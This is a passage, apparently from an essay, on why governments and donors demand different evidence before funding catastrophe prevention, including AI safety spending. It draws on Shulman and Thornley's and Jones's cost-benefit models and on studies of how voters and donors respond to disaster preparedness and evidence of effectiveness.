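5. If all the benefit arrives at the end of the decade and a dollar loses 7% of its present value each year, the total shrinks to $646 billion.

The benefits are therefore about 1.6 times the cost, and about $517 billion of the benefits would go to Americans already alive. Several of the assumptions are deliberately conservative, and Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut in risk. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

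The 0.1pp in the first step is Shulman and Thornley's judgment. To make it plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that each fit what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This explains what the number means but gives no reason to believe it. They say a full defence would need more space than they had.

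Break-even analysis is more informative here. The package pays for itself if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or one-thirtieth of the risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade. An official might reasonably believe that vaccines, inspections and safety research could together do that much, but could not check afterwards whether they had.

The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because the danger is known from history. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the US $16 trillion. If the measures cut the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8%, they would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they cost. The size of that reduction is still a guess.

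The result also depends on which official value of life the analyst uses. American health researchers often use a threshold of $50,000 for a year of healthy life, which Shulman and Thornley consider badly out of date. They calculate that at $100,000 a year, the 0.1-percentage-point cut is worth about $412 billion, so the package only just passes the cost-benefit test. At $50,000, the cut would be worth half that and the package would fail.

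### The same package put to a donor

A donor can save a life for much less. GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for $3,500 to $5,500, according to a reply to the forum question *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?*. The rest of this section uses $5,000 per life.

An impartial donor counts everyone whom the package might save. A 0.1pp cut in the chance of 5 billion deaths saves 5 million lives in expectation, so the package costs $80,000 a life. That is a bargain by the standards of the Department of Transportation, but it is 16 times what the donor would pay to save a life from malaria. Even if the cut were 0.5pp, the package would cost $16,000 a life. To match the malaria charities it would have to cut the risk by 1.6pp, which is most of the 1.85% danger that Shulman and Thornley started with. So the package passes the state's test and fails the donor's, at least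 while both count only people alive today. (Counting years of life instead of lives would make it look slightly worse, because malaria kills mostly small children.)

The comparison isn't quite fair, because malaria charities couldn't spend $400 billion and still save lives for anything like $5,000 each. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes that year's $1 billion as a one-off surge. The AI part of the package is a better comparison, since $10 billion over a decade is also $1 billion a year.

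The cut in risk that a funder needs is

cost ÷ (people counted × amount the funder will pay per life)

For the two funders, without discounting, this gives:

| | US government | Impartial donor |
|---|---|---|
| Amount it will pay per life | $7 million | $5,000 |
| Deaths it counts in a catastrophe | 183 million Americans | 5 billion people |
| Cut needed for the $400 billion package | 0.03pp | 1.6pp |
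| Cut needed for the $10 billion AI programme | 0.0008pp | 0.04pp |

The government would have to believe that the AI programme has about a 1 in 130,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The donor would have to believe that the chance is 1 in 2,500, which is about 50 times as high. The difference in price, $7 million against $5,000, would alone make the donor's requirement 1,400 times as high, but the donor also counts 27 times as many people, which reduces the ratio to about 50. If the government discounts the benefit as Shulman and Thornley do, its requirement doubles and the ratio falls to about 26.

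These numbers determine how much evidence each funder needs. Suppose an analyst estimates that the AI programme would cut the risk by 0.1pp. The US government could fund it even if the analyst had overstated the effect by a factor of 100, but the donor would be making a mistake if the analyst had overstated it by a factor of three. An official can therefore have good reason to pay without settling most disputes about AI safety research, while a donor has to know roughly who is right.

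The donor's cost of saving a life is also uncertain. Coefficient Giving believes that the money it had previously committed to GiveWell's recommendations, a little over $1 billion, has saved more than 100,000 lives. That is closer to $10,000 a life, although some of those programmes mainly aim to raise incomes. At $10,000 a life, the AI programme would need to cut the risk by 0.02 percentage points, still about 25 times the government's figure.

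The $7 million is what Americans will pay for their own safety, while the $5,000 is what it costs to make somebody else safer in a poor country. If Congress valued foreign lives equally and could move money from biodefence to bednets whenever the nets saved more people, it would need evidence as strong as the donor's. Those conditions don't hold, so Congress can fund the package on weaker evidence without being more gullible than the donor.

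The same arithmetic applies to cooperation between governments. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, the US would gain $646 billion, too little to justify funding the measure alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid. Sharing the cost would give a group of impartial donors no such advantage, because each donor already counts the benefits to everyone.

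### Jones's model of AI safety spending

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one package is worth its price, whereas Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how big the budget should be. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), he concludes that in most of the cases he considers, the US could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year to make AI safer, even if it gives no weight to future generations. Gilson (2026), in an account of Jones's work, estimates that this would be more than $310 billion a year.

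Jones published the details in a draft of March 2025. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best level of spending satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

*Effectiveness* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *Risk* is the probability of extinction. *Value of life* is what a person's remaining life is worth, as a multiple of what they consume in a year. US agencies value a life at around $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so the multiple is about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its income.

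The value of life has decades of research behind it, and the risk comes from surveys and expert judgment, whose reliability is discussed later. The effectiveness figure has no particular source. Jones says only that 0.01 seems plausible as a minimum. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks over the number in his slides (Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*). He also asked what the money would buy. Many proposals for making AI safer would change how companies develop it, so safety is hard to treat as a separate purchase.

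Jones's full model allows for diminishing returns. In his baseline case, the risk over the next decade is 1%, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the US should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%.

To test how much his assumptions matter, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. He varied the risk from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the share of that removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate from none to 99%. Average spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those with a small risk or ineffective spending. The 65% is the share of assumptions, drawn from ranges Jones chose, that lead to a budget of at least 1% of GDP, not the probability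 that such a budget would be worthwhile.

The baseline is also hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Giving up 15.8% of income for ten years would cost the average American about $136,000. It would lower their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because Jones counts ten years of spending when he works out how far the risk falls, but appears to count only one year of sacrifice when he weighs the cost. With all ten years of sacrifice counted, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero.

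Safety spending can still be worthwhile. AI researchers in a survey that Jones cites gave median estimates of 5% or 10% for the existential risk from AI, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and his other baseline assumptions, optimal safety spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. But if the published results use the same accounting as the draft, a 1% risk can't justify large budgets unless safety is much cheaper than Jones assumes.

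Shulman and Thornley think prevention is much cheaper than in Jones's baseline, where spending $400 billion over a decade would cut the risk from AI by about 0.0045 percentage points. They expect the same sum to cut the combined risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war by more than 20 times as much. Some of the difference is due to the wider range of dangers, but most is due to two unmeasured guesses about how much a dollar of prevention reduces risk.

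Jones supports his case by comparing AI risk to COVID-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, so he thinks they might pay at least as much to avoid a larger risk from AI. He acknowledges that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. Lashkari notes that the costs of fighting COVID-19 were well defined and the deaths were clearly due to the disease, neither of which is true of AI. Chevalier doubts that benchmarks based on individual deaths show what people would pay to prevent extinction.

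Lashkari also asks whether a government should use a single best guess for the risk when experts disagree so much. It could instead choose the policy with the best outcome under the worst plausible assumptions, a preference that economists call *ambiguity aversion*. If the only doubt were about the size of the danger, this would be a reason to spend more. But the worst plausible assumptions might include safety spending that doesn't work, in which case the cautious choice is to keep the money, however large the danger.

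Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI developer Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. He did this work before the move, and his assumptions are open for anyone to change.

### Why a better alternative demands better evidence

Open Philanthropy raised its standard for grants as the alternative uses of its money improved. It at first expected any grant that helped people alive today to do at least as much good as giving cash to the very poor. It called this the "100x bar", a forerunner of today's 2,000x. But GiveWell kept finding better charities, and by the end of 2018 it had seven that it considered roughly 5 to 15 times as good as cash, with room for another $290 million. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* concluded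 that the bar should be closer to 1,000x.

Staff then looked back at 33 large grants, mostly for US policy and scientific research, for which someone had estimated the value in advance. All 33 cleared 100x, but only eight cleared 1,000x, even though nobody had discovered any problems with the other 25.

The estimates were probably also too high. The staff who produced them usually wanted to make the grant, and they often left out factors that would lower the figure, such as the chance that the research behind a policy was wrong. Open Philanthropy considered its estimates much less reliable than GiveWell's.

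Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, had argued more generally in 2011 that a funder shouldn't take an estimate of expected value literally, even if the person who made it was unbiased. Most programmes are not extraordinary, so when a rough calculation suggests that one is, the calculation is often more likely to be wrong. In his view, the funder should start with a *prior*, a view of how good programmes of this kind tend to be, and adjust it only as far as the quality of the estimate justifies.

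Suppose that the typical programme does 1 unit of good per dollar and that programmes vary around this in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. An analyst estimates that a new programme does 100 units. The *standard error* of the estimate is the typical size of its mistake. The funder should then expect

1 + 99 × 9 / (9 + standard error²)

Suppose a funder's prior has a mean of 1 unit and a standard deviation of 3, and a new estimate of 100 units has a standard error of 30. The funder should expect about 2 units, not 100. The calculation is 1 + 99 × 9/(9 + 900), where 99 is the gap between the estimate and the prior mean, 9 is the square of the prior's standard deviation, and 900 is the square of the standard error.

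Whether the estimate is good enough depends on what else the money could do. The estimate needs a standard error below about 42 to beat an alternative worth 1.5 units, and below about 9.5 to beat one worth 10. The funder with the better alternative therefore needs an estimate more than four times as precise. In a trial, that would take about 20 times as many participants, since halving the standard error requires four times as many.

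A funder with a high bar for funding needs stronger evidence, even if it has no special preference for trials. Karnofsky's argument gives a practical reason for GiveWell's early suspicion of charities' claims. GiveWell already knew of very good programmes, and one supported only by a vague claim was unlikely to be better.

The adjustment also penalises large claims that have large errors. An estimate of 10 with a standard error of 10 falls to about 1.7, while an estimate of 100 with a standard error of 100 falls to about 1.1, so the funder should prefer the proposal with the smaller estimate. This is a problem for catastrophe prevention, where the claims are enormous and the errors are at least as large.

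Choosing between many estimates creates a further problem. Suppose ten programmes each do 10 units of good, and an analyst's estimates are unbiased with a standard error of 5. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 18 on average, so a funder that picks that programme expects about 18 units and gets 10. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It can also lead to worse choices. If the funder could also choose a well-studied programme that was certain to do 12 units, it would still pick one of the inferior ones more than 98% of the time.

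The optimizer's curse is worst when some options have much noisier estimates than others, as when a donor compares AI safety with bednets. It matters less to a ministry choosing between biodefence programmes, because those estimates are about equally noisy. The remedy is to adjust every estimate towards the prior before comparing them, and to adjust the noisy ones most. HM Treasury's instruction to lower estimates of benefit is a rough version of this.

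### The trouble with the bell curve

Karnofsky's adjustment is reliable only if the prior is accurate. In the example above, a programme that does 100 units of good is 33 standard deviations better than average, which a bell curve makes practically impossible. A funder using that prior would have rejected accurate estimates for the contraceptive pill or the Green Revolution. The objection to the bell curve is that the value of programmes has a *fat tail*, meaning that extraordinary successes are rare but far more common than a bell curve allows.

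Open Philanthropy looked at five compilations of cost-effectiveness estimates for health and social programmes. In all five, the estimates followed a roughly *log-normal* distribution, which means that each step of one standard deviation multiplies cost-effectiveness by the same factor. That factor was about five to ten.

If the prior is instead log-normal, with each standard deviation multiplying the value by ten, an estimate of 100 beats an alternative worth 10 as long as its typical error is less than a factor of 10. It beats an alternative worth 1.5 as long as the error is less than a factor of about 1,650. These figures use the median of the funder's adjusted view. The average, which hits-based giving relies on, would be higher because it includes a small chance of a huge success. A fat tail therefore makes it reasonable to fund long shots on much weaker evidence, though a funder with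 a better alternative still needs a more accurate estimate.

It isn't clear how fat the tail is. Open Philanthropy warned that errors in the compilations would make programmes look more varied than they are, and it remained more sceptical of claims that a health programme was 100 or 1,000 times as good as cash than of claims that one was 10 times as good. The compilations cover programmes such as vaccination and job training. Nobody has a similar list for catastrophe prevention, where hardly any programme has a known result. A donor must therefore choose a prior for AI safety largely by judgment, and two reasonable donors could differ by a factor of a hundred on the value of the same proposal.

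### Counting people who don't exist yet

The donor who rejected the $400 billion package counted only people alive today. *Longtermists*, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, would also count the people who would never live if humanity died out. For the package to match the malaria charities, a catastrophe would have to be as bad as the deaths of 80 billion people, rather than 5 billion. If every such catastrophe caused extinction, the donor would have to believe that extinction would prevent at least 75 billion future lives. If only one in ten did, the number would be 750 billion.

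The number of future lives at stake depends on how dangerous the future is. If humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century, it can expect to survive about four more centuries after this one. With 10 billion births a century, that is 40 billion lives, and the package still fails. If the risk drops to 0.1% a century once people have learned to manage the new technologies, the expected number of future lives is about 10 trillion, and the package passes easily. So believing that extinction is likely can weaken the case for preventing it now, unless the danger is temporary.

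For the AI programme, adding a much smaller number of future lives, 40 billion, would lower the cut that the donor needs from 0.04pp to about 0.004pp. Jones finds a similar effect when he adds a single future generation the size of the present one, which raises his baseline spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

Counting future people also changes which dangers come first. Ord estimates a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century, but only a 0.1% chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. He puts the chance of AI permanently destroying those prospects at 10%. A government that wants to save its own citizens therefore has strong reason to work on nuclear war, while a longtermist donor would move some of the money to AI and engineered pandemics.

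Shulman and Thornley don't think governments should decide this way. They object that many people don't regard it as an overwhelming loss if future generations never exist. They also object that the argument "overshoots". If extinction would be trillions of times worse than an ordinary death, a government should be willing to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for a tiny reduction in the risk, a policy no democratic government could keep for long. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, or hold back useful technologies that carry very small dangers.

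Ord disagreed. Many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without asking for unlimited sacrifice. Some people feel they owe it to earlier generations not to let humanity end with them. Someone can also believe that future people matter equally and still accept limits on what a state may force its citizens to give up, just as people who value foreigners equally don't usually conclude that the state may take everything from its citizens to help foreigners. Ord's own proposal was moderate. The world was spending less than a thousandth of a percent of its output on protecting its future, and he wanted it to spend at least 100 times as much, with 1% as a possible long-term goal.

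Thornley answered that they meant the argument based on the huge number of possible future people, and he agreed that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot. But those arguments don't specify how much a measure must reduce the risk for each $1 billion it costs. Ord and Thornley both seem to be right. Ord shows that concern for the future need not lead to extreme policies, but an official with a budget still needs that figure, which can't be derived from the claim that extinction is especially bad.

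Shulman and Thornley propose to get that number from the public. Some measures, such as refuges stocked and staffed to survive a global disaster, do little for people alive today but could help humanity recover. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for such measures out of concern for future generations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis could justify the government spending $1.65 billion a year on them. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, and might have some success. In one survey, the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

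Shulman and Thornley also expect this policy to reduce the risk of extinction almost as much as a longtermist government would, because the best measures save enough present lives to justify their cost and because each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. In their illustration, safer research practices cut a 1% risk from engineered pathogens to 0.5%. A detection network that would also have halved the original risk then removes only another 0.25 percentage points. If they are right, a donor who expects governments to fund the best measures could add fairly little protection by funding what they leave out, and would have even less reason to expect the next dollar to do more good there than if spent on bednets.

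## Whether voters and donors reward unproven prevention

Governments and philanthropists may ask for different evidence partly because they answer to different people. Officials may pay for unproven prevention because they fear voters will blame them if a disaster comes, and charities may collect evidence from trials because donors want a result they can trace to their own gift. Researchers have tested parts of both claims with election returns, surveys and experiments.

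### Relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and firefighter training. They tested whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that had received more money than usual, after allowing for the national swing, disaster damage and the party's previous vote there.

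Healy and Malhotra found that when disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. They calculated that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, its effect would be less than a sixth of the effect of relief.

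This would be unremarkable if preparedness were a waste of money, but Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of damage. They got there in four steps:

1. A 1% rise in preparedness spending over the two previous election cycles went with a 0.105% fall in disaster damage in the current one.
2. Damage in the later cycles averaged $47 billion, so the 1% rise prevented about $49.4 million of damage.
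3. The 1% rise cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle.
4. Flood works go on preventing damage for years. With interest at 4% a year, and works that lose 6% of their value a year, the total comes to about $15.

The margin of error in the first step alone means the $15 estimate could be anything from about $3 to $27. Nobody assigned the spending at random, so counties that received more may have differed in other ways. The estimate is also an average over everything the government bought, and the next project would probably do less good because agencies tend to start with the most urgent ones. But even $3 of avoided damage per dollar is a good return, and voters gave presidents no credit for the spending.

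The result counts against the idea that voters push governments into unproven prevention. If voters don't reward flood defences that work, they seem unlikely to reward defences that nobody can test.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. Voters gave no more credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term, which suggests that the reason was not confusion about which president to thank. Relief in the year before the election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so a focus on recent spending does not seem to be the reason either. Large preparedness projects also won no more votes than small ones. The clearest pattern was that relief payments to individuals won votes, while relief for whole communities, such as debris removal, won none.

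Voters may reward a president for money paid to them directly, such as a cheque to a farmer, but apparently not for spending that helps a whole town, such as clearing a road. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness if they received the money themselves.

Some of the link between relief and votes could arise because presidents send more relief to places where their support is already strong or growing. Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote that the president's party had won there in the previous election. Healy and Malhotra allowed for the previous vote, but they couldn't allow for everything a White House knows about where it is gaining support.

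### What voters say they want

When researchers ask Americans directly, they get nearly the opposite answer. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, published in the *Journal of Politics* in April 2026, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. They registered their main hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the results that look good.

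In a 2021 survey, 69% of respondents wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The questions on spending said that more spending might mean higher taxes, and support for spending more on prevention was still slightly higher than support for spending more on relief.

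These opinions held up fairly well when people read arguments against them. Gilens and colleagues gave respondents a list of reasons to favour one kind of spending, then a list of reasons to favour the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with putting prevention first was 0.80 among people who had read only the case for it and 0.72 among people who had read both cases. The corresponding figures for putting relief first were 0.61 and 0.55. Before the survey mentioned either idea, 30% of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33% brought up relief.

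The most direct challenge to Healy and Malhotra was a question about a governor running for re-election. Respondents considered a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention, and one who had declined to do so. They also considered the same choice about relief. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

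COVID-19 was still killing many Americans in 2021, so the 2023 follow-up survey was an important check on the earlier results. Support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, and support for more relief spending by 3.0. Taken at face value, these declines nearly erase prevention's four-point lead from 2021. But respondents still strongly favoured prevention when they had to rank the two.

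Answering a survey has no consequences for the respondent, so Gilens and colleagues also checked real votes. They found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Eleven were proposals that a legislature had put to voters at a general election, and nine of those (82%) passed, compared with 75% of all such proposals over a similar period. If one more had failed, the rate would have been 73%, so the comparison shows only that prevention is about as popular as other things legislatures ask voters to approve. For one measure, a 2006 Californian flood-defence bond, they also found a late statewide poll that put support at 59.6%. The measure won 64.3% of the vote.

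### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Both results could be right, because voters make different decisions in a ballot measure and a presidential election. In a ballot measure, they vote on one project with a stated price. In a presidential election, they choose between two people by weighing many things at once, and most have probably never heard what the government spent on their county's levees. Unlike those voters, people answering the survey question about the governor knew exactly what the governor had done, because the question described it.

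Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation. They point out that news coverage of disasters concentrates on immediate damage, so people hear about relief but seldom about prevention. They also cite Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A legislator who believes that has no reason to tell voters about a new floodwall, and voters who don't know about it can't reward the legislator for it.

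There is a little evidence that publicity helps prevention win votes. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters and involved local businesses and leaders. According to Healy and Malhotra, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. But FEMA chose the communities, which may have been moving towards the Democrats anyway.

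Surveys also record preferences that are too weak to affect how people vote. Suppose that 70,000 of a county's 100,000 voters prefer prevention to relief, but none of them would change their vote over it. Another 2,000 receive relief cheques, and 500 of those switch to the president's party. A poll would show a large majority for prevention, but the election results would show that only relief won votes. This fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that only payments to individuals won votes.

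A more serious problem is that Gilens and colleagues told respondents that prevention is when the government "spends ahead to prevent a future disaster", which assumes that the spending works. The survey is therefore good evidence that Americans would like to prevent disasters, but not that they would pay for a measure that might do nothing.

### Do voters care whether prevention works?

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) came closer to testing this by asking 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. By Gilens and colleagues' account, the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. This near-even split doesn't show the preference for relief that election returns suggest, or the large majority for prevention that Gilens and colleagues found. It still gives preparedness a far larger share than the federal budget has.

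Bechtel and Mannino then described a dam that would cut the damage from a flood by about $20 million, on a river that floods once every ten years. They told some respondents that it would cost $2 million, others $8 million and others $14 million. The dam would save an average of $2 million a year, so even at $14 million it would pay for itself in seven years, ignoring interest. More than 60% of respondents supported spending sums in that range.

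Bechtel and Mannino found that people's support for preparedness rose when they were told it was more effective and fell when they were told it cost more, by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference, whether the researchers measured it by people's own reports or by records of local damage. Patient people were more willing to invest in preparedness than impatient ones.

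So voters appear to use evidence when someone gives it to them. But the dam's benefits were stated as fact, and no official can give the public a similar figure for an AI safety programme.

*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann 2023), a working paper from the Governance and Local Development Institute, is the only one of these studies to separate effort from success. Hartmann interviewed 810 people in 36 villages in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. He used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between two imaginary options whose features the researcher varies at random. Each respondent judged six pairs of candidates for parliament who had handled a recent flood differently. Because the features were random, Hartmann could estimate how much each one added to a candidate's support.

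| What the candidate did | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Put a lot of work into a preparedness plan | +5 points |
| Attended meetings to coordinate relief | +9 points |
| Had a preparedness plan that limited the damage | +11 points |
| Donated funds to the village | +12 points |
| Visited the site and talked to victims | +16 points |
| Embezzled humanitarian aid | −24 points |

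Respondents gave less credit for working on preparedness than on relief. But when a plan had limited the damage, they valued it about as much as a donation to the village. Hartmann concluded that voters like prevention as much as relief but expect it to fail, so they withhold credit until they see it succeed.

If Hartmann is right, voters have their own standard of evidence, and prevention of rare catastrophes will almost never meet it while a politician is in office. But the experiment doesn't establish this firmly. Each profile told respondents whether the plan had worked, so they didn't have to guess, and their low opinion of the effort may have had another cause. Perhaps they thought planning was easier than attending meetings. Hartmann also didn't register the hypothesis in advance. He does report further evidence, which he calls suggestive. Across the six rounds, respondents who happened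 to see more candidates who had worked hard on a successful plan gave more credit for planning work.

A distrustful voter could also have good reason to prefer relief. Hartmann describes a theoretical model by Gailmard and Patty in which politicians know more than voters about whether prevention is necessary, and corrupt politicians can profit from contracts for it. Voters can't tell whether a new dam was a wise precaution or a favour to a builder, but they can see that a flooded village needs food. In the model, voters reward relief even though they would willingly pay for honest prevention.

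The surveys give this theory little support. In Malawi, respondents punished corruption heavily, but a corrupt record didn't change how much credit candidates got for preparedness. In the US, Gilens and colleagues asked respondents to rate reasons for putting relief first, and respondents rated the risk of corruption below several others.

### Blame after a disaster

Fear of blame might be enough to make an official pay for prevention without voters' gratitude, but that fear is weaker when the disaster is unlikely to happen during the official's term. Suppose a city has a 1% chance of a catastrophic flood each year. The chance of a flood during a four-year term is about 4%. A mayor who cancels the floodwall will probably leave office before a flood comes, and can spend the money on something that voters see every day.

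Voters do not reliably blame the people in charge when a flood comes. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that American voters punished the party in power for droughts and floods, which no president can control. Healy and Malhotra found at most a weak effect, too small to distinguish from zero. In one large American city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election, most residents surveyed had an opinion about whether government policy had left their neighbourhood more or less prepared, and those opinions were associated with opposition to the mayor. Such judgements could make officials invest in prevention, but only if a disaster happens close to an election and residents connect the damage to a policy.

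A disaster can also change what voters elsewhere will pay for, as Hurricane Katrina did when it flooded New Orleans in August 2005. Seven months earlier, experts had described the weak levees of California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb". After Katrina, Californians approved the $4.1 billion flood bond, whose supporters relied on the example of New Orleans in their ballot argument. The bond also won majorities in Los Angeles and Orange Counties, although most of the work wouldn't protect them directly.

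Between January 2005 and the vote, voters had seen what a failed levee does, but nothing about the engineering of the levees had changed. A salient disaster lowers the standard of evidence voters apply, because they become willing to pay for protection without learning anything new about whether that particular protection works.

Public interest in prevention doesn't last after a disaster. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top priority. The questions weren't identical, so part of the drop may come from the wording, but Healy and Malhotra give an older example of the same pattern. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began to improve the city's levees and expected to finish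 in 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Katrina struck in 2005.

Blame can also push governments away from prevention. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that the agency had moved towards relief partly because critics of its response to the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on its failure to help victims afterwards. Most coverage of Katrina was also about the bungled rescue. The federal government later sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, and the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008, although they had other troubles by then. An official who wants to avoid such blame will fund rescue equipment and emergency supplies before floodwalls.

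When blame does lead to spending on prevention, the money goes to whatever resembles the last disaster. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US spent heavily on airport security, which every passenger could see. Federal spending to prepare for floods, hurricanes and earthquakes fell by about two-thirds between the 2000 and 2004 election cycles, while grants to fire departments, mostly connected with terrorism, grew quickly. Healy and Malhotra suspect that voters encouraged too much protection against terrorism and too little against natural disasters.

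Political accountability therefore explains some unproven prevention, especially counterterrorism, but it doesn't explain the asteroid survey well. When Congress set NASA's 140-metre target in 2005, there had been no asteroid disaster in living memory and hardly anyone could have been voting on the subject. The duty to protect, or the interest of a few legislators and astronomers, seems a more likely explanation for such a programme. For most dangers that haven't struck recently, electoral pressure should make governments spend less on prevention, however good the evidence.

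### What donors do with evidence

Donors might seem more likely than voters to insist on proof, since a charity has to persuade them to give their own money. Karlan and Wood (2017), in *The Effect of Effectiveness*, tested this with Freedom from Hunger, a US charity that made small loans to poor women. In June 2007 and October 2008, the charity mailed its past donors randomly assigned versions of an appeal.

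*The effect of effectiveness information on charitable giving* describes different versions of a charity's appeal to donors. One version included a passage about Rita, a woman with five hungry children and a small plot of mango trees, whom many lenders would have considered too poor to repay a loan. Another replaced this passage with a paragraph about how independent researchers had measured the charity's impact with a randomized evaluation, the method that medical researchers use.

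Karlan and Wood found that the scientific evidence made no difference on average, either to the chance that someone gave or to the size of the gift. But people who had previously made large gifts became more likely to give and gave more, while people who had made small ones became less likely to give.

Karlan and Wood thought this might happen because donors have different motives. Some want a problem solved, a motive economists call *altruism*. Others give for the *warm glow*, the pleasant feeling of having helped. Altruists should make larger gifts to fewer charities, choosing the ones they think do the most good. In the 2014 version of the paper, Karlan and Wood predicted that evidence would encourage altruists and might discourage warm-glow donors, either by interrupting the emotion or by reminding them that aid can fail.

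The results fit the theory but don't prove it. The letter about science also left out a passage about Rita, so small donors may have reacted to the missing story rather than to the evidence. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, reports in its summary *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment* that infrequent donors showed no significant change, perhaps because they were less likely to read the letters. The "large donors" on this mailing list were still members of the public answering an appeal, not foundations with research staff.

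Still, this is close to a direct test of whether ordinary donors want trials, and most evidently didn't want one enough to give more. The charity had the sort of evidence that GiveWell looks for, but it would have done better with small donors by not mentioning it.

### Risk as an excuse

People who decline to give often say that they can't be sure the money will help. The economist Christine Exley tested whether this is their real reason in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016). She first measured how large a donation to the American Red Cross each participant valued as much as $10 for themselves. She then offered choices between guaranteed sums and lotteries, some of which paid the participant and some the charity.

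In Exley's study, participants choosing between a certain donation and a risky one treated the charity's risk much as they treated risk to their own money. When they could keep money for themselves instead, they were put off more by a chance that the charity would get nothing and less by a chance that they would get nothing themselves. Both changes left them with more money, and Exley concluded that they were using risk as an excuse to give less.

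Suppose someone considers a 50% chance of a $20 donation as good as a certain $9 donation. If she is consistent, she should be willing to pay the same amount for either. Exley's participants instead behaved as if the risky donation were worth less when they had to pay for it.

Donors who want an excuse not to give can easily find one in catastrophe prevention, because nearly every gift to it will probably achieve nothing visible. More evidence might not bring in much money from them, since they could find another excuse. But Exley's experiment also suggests that people who have already decided to give away a fixed sum shouldn't be unusually afraid of risk when they choose between charities. A donor who gives 10% of her income every year would fund pandemic research by giving less to bednets, not by spending less on her holiday. If she still insists on a trial, she is probably not looking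 for an excuse to keep the money.

### Traceable money and traceable results

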